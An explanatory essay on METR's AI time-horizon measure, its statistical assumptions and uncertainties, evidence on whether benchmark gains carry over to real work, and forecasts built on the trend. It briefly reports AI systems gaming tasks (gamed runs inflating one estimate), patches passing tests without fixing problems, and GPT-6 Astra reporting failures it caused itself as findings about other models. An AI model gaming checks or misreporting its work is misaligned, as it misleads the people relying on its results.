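Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Since log₂ counts doublings, the term in the inner brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. For a task as long as the horizon, this term is zero, so the predicted chance of success is logistic(0), or one half. The fitting procedure finds, for each model separately, the h and b that make the observed results most probable.

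Models tend to succeed or fail on similar tasks together, so METR gives less weight to tasks from large families. Each task in a family of nine counts a third as much as a task with no relatives, so the whole family counts as three tasks instead of nine.

### A two-hour horizon, worked through

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is logistic(0.6 × −2) = logistic(−1.2), or about 23%.

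The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed four times out of five. The logistic function reaches 0.8 at about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes.

The curve gives a time horizon of only 36 seconds at 99% reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many very short tasks and would be sensitive to faulty ones. If one task in a hundred were faulty, a model would have to solve all the others to reach 99%.

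The shape of the curve is an assumption too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. It also tries a curve in which the probability of success decays exponentially with the time a person needs, as it would if each minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The table compares the two curves for a model with a two-hour horizon.

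| Task length | METR's curve, b = 0.6 | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 8% | less than 0.01% |

On the Project Euler problems, both methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude. But the table shows how much the choice of method matters for tasks far beyond the horizon, so a 50% horizon is a poor basis for predicting how often a model will succeed at a task ten times as long. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* treats METR's curve as a convenient description of the results and doesn't claim that it explains how models fail.

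A model with an even chance of solving tasks of a given length can still solve some of them every time and fail others every time. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's fitted probabilities were right and the runs were independent. Six runs of a task therefore provide less information than the number suggests, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on how many different tasks there are.

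### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents complete a task, METR finds that they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and look up less. A slow agent and a fast one that solved the same tasks would have the same horizon.

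Long horizons also require long tasks, not just a large quantity of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would take someone a thousand hours, but METR would count them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

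The human in METR's definition is also a professional who has never seen the project before, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who knows the code well might finish it much faster.

Each horizon applies to a particular set of tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differ widely, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The next section covers tasks that need judgement, which are a separate problem.

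### From minutes to a working week

The original paper found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By January 2026, METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised another 53, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to game.

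METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

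GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR had also switched to different evaluation software, but found that this had a fairly small effect. On the original tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Most of the change in the estimates came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

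Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the recent trend became steeper. The next table gives the doubling times.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models released before 2023. The choice of starting year matters much more than the choice of tasks. Depending on the starting year, the same analysis gives a doubling time of 197 days, which means the horizon grows between three and four times in a year, or 89 days, which means it grows about 17 times. The difference suggests that growth sped up around 2024, but the shorter period also contains fewer models, so each one has more effect on the estimated doubling time.

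*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

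METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

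That is about 110 days, which lies between the two recent doubling times from January. So the rapid growth has continued, but there is no clear sign that it has sped up again. A rough check gives a similar figure. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings. OpenAI had released Astra by the end of September 2026, about ten months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which implies a doubling time of around three and a half months. The check is rough because METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

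### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

To estimate a horizon precisely, evaluators need shorter tasks that the model usually solves and longer tasks that it usually doesn't. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than about 30 hours. A 40-hour horizon estimated from those tasks would be longer than any task the model had attempted.

Suppose b is 0.6 again. A model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about 65% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 77%. Now suppose the test contains 31 eight-hour tasks, and a model either always solves or always fails each one. The success rate then has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the 12-point difference between the models. The test could not reliably distinguish the two models, even though one has twice the horizon of the other.

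Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 was close enough to the limit of what the tasks can measure that the upper end of its interval was about 5.5 times the central estimate.

METR also measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Measuring the rest would be expensive, because METR would have to pay several experts to spend days on each task, and some would fail. Errors in the estimates would mostly affect the time horizons of the newest models, because only those models solve many long tasks.

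Errors in the estimated times could noticeably affect the trend. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes 18 months later, which is six doublings, or one every three months. If the estimated times made Opus 4.5's horizon look twice as long as it was, there were only five doublings, or one about every 3.6 months. The growth would still be very fast. The same error would matter less over the whole period since 2019, which includes more doublings.

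The scoring of gamed runs can matter even more. It alone moved GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

### Are longer tasks really harder for AI?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems released up to May 2026.

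They used item-response theory, a branch of statistics developed for examinations. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their simpler model, which they apply to AI systems and tasks, the chance of success follows

`log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)`

where α is the AI system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this becomes METR's curve, with the horizon determined by α and β. Nguyen and Fithian instead let f bend wherever the data required it, as long as it never went down. All the AI systems share the same f and the same β. A second model adds a separate difficulty for each task and lets related tasks be unusually easy or hard together.

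Over most of the range, the fitted f is nearly straight, so human time predicts difficulty well. But f is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 2 minutes are roughly as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30.

Small improvements can therefore produce large jumps in the horizon. Suppose an AI system solves 52% of 4-minute tasks and 48% of 15-minute tasks, so its horizon lies between 4 and 15 minutes. If the next version solves three percentage points more tasks at every length, it solves 51% of the 15-minute tasks, and its horizon moves past 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

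To check that their curves were better and not just more flexible, they divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group once. Both models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

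The criticism therefore applies mainly to older systems such as GPT-4o. The current leaders' horizons are far above the flat region, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's ability α without converting it into time, and rescaled the results, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's chart thus seems to track the growth of ability on these tasks well, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

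An ability score of this kind can replace the time horizon when the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks and doesn't need human completion times. However, its scores have no everyday meaning, whereas most people have some idea of what two hours of work involves.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not how much better, so they can't answer questions about how fast AI is progressing. The time horizon was partly an attempt to solve this problem by using a unit from outside the benchmark. The flat region suggests that it succeeded only in part, because a doubling of human time can represent very different amounts of improvement. But the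 essay's objection is too strong if it means that the scale is useless. Outside the flat region, success falls fairly steadily as human time doubles, and a rise in time horizons from minutes to days is hard to explain as only a change in ranking.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that nothing guarantees a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty beyond the present range, and METR's November estimates depend on tasks beyond that range. If difficulty stops rising with length at around a working week, horizons could jump from days to months with little real improvement. If difficulty rises more steeply, progress could look slower than it is.

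### Errors in the human times

METR's standard calculation treats the time humans take to complete each task as exact, although it is often based on only a few people. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

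The horizons were less stable. People differ greatly in how fast they work, and the ones METR hired might be systematically faster or slower than typical experts. If that difference were as large as the spread between individuals, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours 15 minutes, before adding statistical uncertainty.

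The doubling time barely changes because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If all the human times are half what they should be, all the horizons are too, but the best model still has 64 times the horizon of an older one, which is six doublings. On METR's chart, the whole line moves up or down, but its slope stays the same.

One likely source of error is that METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, so a task that half the people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A five-hour horizon would become roughly six and a half to seven and a half hours.

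METR, on the other hand, thinks its human times are probably too long, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs know much more about the project. Both can be right, because counting failures gives a better estimate of how long the tasks take outsiders, while METR's caveat concerns people who already know the work. Comparing an agent with an experienced employee therefore requires a shorter horizon, but how much shorter can't be determined from these data.

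An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If METR did, a typical expert would need longer for the long tasks than the recorded times suggest, so the newest models' horizons would be too low compared with the older ones, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. If the estimated times for long tasks are too high, true growth would be slower than reported. More measured times are needed to tell which effect is larger.

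### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted the time horizons with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Their disagreement with METR is hard to settle from early data, because the first part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

METR fitted an exponential, a straight line, and a hyperbola, which grows faster than any exponential, to the time horizons of AI models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, a small change in the data can enormously change the level at which the fitted curve flattens.

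Later results rule out an early ceiling on the time horizon. A standard logistic S-curve is symmetrical, so it grows fastest at half its final height. If the horizon had already passed that point when Opus 4.5 reached about 5.3 hours, it could not have exceeded about 11 hours. A horizon of roughly a working week is well above that limit. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was weaker evidence because its confidence interval extended down to 5.3 hours.

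An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit everything METR has published. Growth in the horizon will probably slow at some point, but the data are too limited to estimate when.

A single exponential growth rate for the whole period seems too slow for recent years. Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the best models had about twice that by November. The change in METR's tasks makes the size of the difference uncertain.

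### How the token budget changes the result

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that time horizons grow with the token budget. This is unsurprising, because long tasks are the most likely to run out of tokens.

A bigger budget can lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The model with a two-hour horizon solves 23% of eight-hour tasks. If a bigger budget raised that figure to 50%, its horizon would be eight hours, four times as long, with no change to the model itself.

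METR gives its agents a token limit and a time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. This should prevent the worst underestimates. But if a model keeps solving more tasks as its token limit rises, no limit is clearly high enough, and the model's time horizon depends on which limit is used.

Part of the growth in time horizons could also reflect greater spending per task, because newer models may be better at turning extra tokens into progress. That is still a real gain in what AI systems can do, but someone with a small budget would get less of it. Measuring how much of the growth comes from the models alone would require running older and newer models at matched budgets.

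## Do test results carry over to real work?

AI systems are usually less useful at work than their test scores suggest. Software maintainers would reject many patches that pass a benchmark's tests, and a trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2026 AI systems had become much more useful, and one of the best had made a large gain on a test that uses paid freelance projects. But AI systems still did badly at some work that depends on judgement and gives no quick sign of success or failure.

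### Would a project accept the code?

SWE-bench's hidden tests check what a patch does. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care how it is written, because someone will have to read and modify the code later. To measure how much difference this makes, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review patches as they would in real life. Five models from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of these had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

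Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Its figures imply that this share is about 60% before the adjustment and a little over 40% after it.

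The comparison with human patches is not quite fair to the models. The human patches were finished versions, which developers had often revised after reviewers' comments, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though real projects often require tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities.

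The maintainers rejected patches that did not fix the problem, broke other code or were badly written, for instance by ignoring the project's conventions. Stricter hidden tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds, but not poor code quality. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

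METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good patches. It showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. Unfair tests therefore seem to have had little effect on the models' scores in these three projects, although OpenAI's audit found such tests in at least a tenth of all SWE-bench Verified tasks.

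Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current systems. But the study shows that a test score and an acceptance rate can be very different, even for the same patches.

### Do people work faster with AI?

Employers care more about whether AI helps staff get more done than whether its patches are acceptable at the first attempt. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The slowdown surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

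The slowdown is specific to the tools of early 2025. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed will stay relevant for longer, because many claims about the benefits of AI rest on such estimates.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows how AI changed the time tasks took.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
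|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these numbers alone don't establish a speed-up. METR thinks there was one, probably larger than the estimates, because the trial lost the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

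Withholding even a few such tasks can change a trial's result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving. METR points out that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the bias, but that minority may account for much of the benefit.

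The follow-up had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers did not finish all their no-AI tasks, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That may well be true, given what the developers told METR in interviews, but the measured times are weak evidence for it.

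Even an accurate measure of speed can mislead about how much value AI adds. Some developers in the follow-up chose different tasks when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about value to the respondents, their teams or their managers. If AI lets someone build a tool in one hour instead of ten, they have worked ten times as fast, but the gain in value may be close to nothing if nobody needed the tool.

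One way to avoid the selection problem is to give everyone the same task and let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active human time to reduce the runtime of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

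That is a large gain between two models released about four months apart. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. It also used only one task, which suits AI well because anyone can time the script after each change and see whether the change helped.

### What happened when a better model disappeared

A natural experiment on everyday programming gave a very different result. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

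The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Users did not slow down without it. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned. Across five upgrades from one Claude model to the next, Hua found a change of −0.9 points, which was also not statistically significant.

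Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not translate into more finished work. The data don't support such a strong conclusion, because merge rates had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 was released, the people who later used it already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge in this study therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, whereas METR's maintainers were judging other people's work.

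The number of pull requests is a better measure because it has no ceiling, but a corrected typo and a new payment system each count as one. A developer with a stronger model might attempt harder changes at the same rate. Hua found no meaningful change in the type of work, but nobody measured how hard the tasks were.

The study and the pilot are compatible if a stronger model helps mainly with difficult work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this pattern in a later pair of models, finding Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but recommending it for tasks that are unusually hard, long or complex. Hua's data may show the same pattern. Fable 5's users named it in 82% of their pull requests in the first three days, but in only 27% once access returned. Some may have decided that Opus 4.8 was good enough for routine work, though cost or habit could also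 explain the drop.

### Paid and in-house work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that someone paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. According to a reader's comment under an Epoch AI article, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, and 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

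Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, show a large gain on this index. The gain is some of the best evidence that recent progress extends beyond automatically graded tests, because it rests on comparison with a professional's finished work. Mowshowitz thinks this result alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible for AI.

Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 may not extend to all professional work, though. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 keeps a small lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two other benchmarks in which a judge assesses the finished product. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. The client has to write a brief that an outsider can follow, so more of the relevant information is likely to be in the files.

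*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave models its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Evaluators apply the standards they would apply to an employee, broken down into a list of requirements. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

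In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a second round in November with six models, including the two that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard for employees.

This result is less negative than it sounds, because Epoch AI had already dropped a task that AI could do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. A test that drops tasks once models master them will consist mostly of tasks that models fail, so an estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work can be automated has to include chart-making as well.

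### Judgement without quick feedback

A manager can usually recognise a bad chart in seconds, but it can take months to find out whether a research group chose the right question. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks closer to this harder-to-judge kind in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

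The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations designed by people would have passed the same review, since research groups also reject many of their own ideas. The second result is more informative because it includes a human comparison. It probably draws on the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 in September.

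METR had seen signs of the same weakness earlier in the year. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks a computer can check, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

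METR based the favourable part of that judgement mainly on the model's strong performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a popular competition in AI research and development. A speedrun gives feedback that METR's evaluation-design task lacks. Someone who tries a bad idea sees a disappointing result and can try something else.

But someone who designs a bad evaluation may get normal-looking scores and discover only much later that they don't measure anything important. Both findings would make sense if current models are good at learning from results but poor at deciding what is worth doing when they can't use results to correct themselves. This is only a hypothesis, since each finding is based on so few tasks.

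### Why scores run ahead of usefulness

A benchmark task has to be self-contained, but real work depends on information that people pick up from colleagues and past discussions. OpenAI notes that developers wrote the issues and pull requests in SWE-bench for each other, often during long exchanges, so the issue alone may leave out what everyone involved already knew. A solution that no maintainer would accept can pass if the hidden tests don't check an unwritten requirement. In METR's study, this was much more common than tests rejecting a reasonable solution.

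Models also fail to meet standards they have been shown, so missing information is only part of the explanation. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a new graphic. The model's graphic was too crowded to communicate its point, while Epoch AI's designer produced a clean, simple chart. A style guide could ban crowded charts, but what to leave out depends on the chart's purpose. This kind of quality is hard to test, so most benchmarks don't measure it.

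Slow or missing feedback lets mistakes go unnoticed. In a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. No program crashed and no test failed, so Astra did not get the kind of error message that agents use so well when they write code.

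Developers also have more trouble training models for work like this, because they can't wait a year to learn whether each of a million proposed research directions worked. Benchmarks and training both favour tasks that a computer can grade immediately, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to what a model can do on other tasks.

### Is the gap only a lag?

A common reply is that models' performance on real work lags behind their benchmark scores and will catch up as they improve. Hong and colleagues expect something like this. They think a model's ability to do a task has little economic effect while a person still has to check and repair every result, and that the model takes over the task once it meets the whole standard.

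Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 95% it will succeed in 60% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. The model's usefulness can therefore stay near zero while its score rises most of the way, and then increase quickly. The requirements of a real task are not independent, so the change should be less abrupt, but a low rate of finished work today could still be followed by rapid automation.

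People also learn to use the tools. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a project in which a maintainer at first had to tell a coding agent not to edit a particular file, and merged its work only after revisions. The same maintainer later merged another of the agent's pull requests with little discussion, after it had passed 13 of 15 automatic checks. The paper attributes such changes to teams getting better at writing prompts and judging the agents' code. Reviewers might also discuss less because they have become less strict, and METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write more of the code.

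METR's maintainer study doesn't establish whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is closing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, which would mean the gap is widening, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, adjusted acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

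The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because it compares AI systems released at different times with professional work. Fable 5.2's large gain is what we would expect if the lag explanation were right. The explanation looks plausible for work with a clear brief and a product that people can inspect. METR's tasks that test judgement without quick feedback are too few and too new to show a trend.

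If the gap is a lag, its length matters to anyone who uses benchmarks to predict when AI will be able to do a job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's recent estimates suggest, real work at OpenAI would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks.

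That estimate is very rough. The benchmark figures are extrapolations. A company's staff also know their own code, so a task that takes them an hour might take the outsiders in METR's tests several, which could account for part of the factor of 33. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, which would lengthen the lag over time, but four months of data from one company is too little to establish that.

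## How do these measures enter forecasts of AI progress?

Many AI forecasts predict when AI systems will be able to do most of the work of AI research and so speed up their own development. Writing software is a large part of that work, so coding results are a natural starting point. The simplest forecasts extend the time-horizon trend. More elaborate ones estimate how much AI already speeds up its developers, and several of those changed sharply in November 2026.

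### Extending the trend

Extending the trend requires three numbers: the current horizon, its doubling time and the target horizon. The number of doublings needed is log₂(target ÷ current), and multiplying this by the doubling time gives the time until the target is reached.

A forecast can start from 16 hours, the task length above which METR considered its measurements unreliable in May 2026, and estimate when AI will reach a working month of 167 hours. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. It would take about 12 months at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, or 24 months at seven months per doubling, the rate METR first reported for the years since 2019. The table changes one assumption at a time.

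| Assumption | Doublings | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 hours to a working month, at 50% reliability | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| Start from 40 hours instead | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| Demand 80% reliability | 5.7 | 20 | 40 |
| Aim for a working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Aim for a working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| Allow for real work lagging tests by a factor of 33 | 8.4 | 30 | 59 |

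The 80% row uses the curve from the earlier worked example, where the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% one. The last row uses the gap that Naam found between benchmark-based horizons and OpenAI's internal work. The answers range from five months to almost five years, and all depend on the trend continuing unchanged.

A forecast date can shift by a year depending on how many hours count as a week. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and extends the trend of task length doubling every seven months. It predicts that AI will manage a week-long task in 2028, a month-long task in 2029 and a year-long task in 2031. Those dates fit the trend if a week means all 168 hours. If a week means 40 working hours, the trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027, and METR's estimates suggest that the best models could already manage them by November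 2026.

It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, whereas a month-long project divides fairly easily and a year-long one almost has to be divided. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, then agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continued progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it works even partly, the months and years on the chart matter less than they seem to, and the table extrapolates the wrong quantity. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need to complete it.

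### Does the line bend?

Extending the straight line on METR's chart assumes a constant doubling time. Epoch AI tested that assumption on four measures of capability. It fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each predicted results up to six months ahead. On the three measures that had accelerated, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for models that do not reason at length and a steeper one for those that do.

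Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

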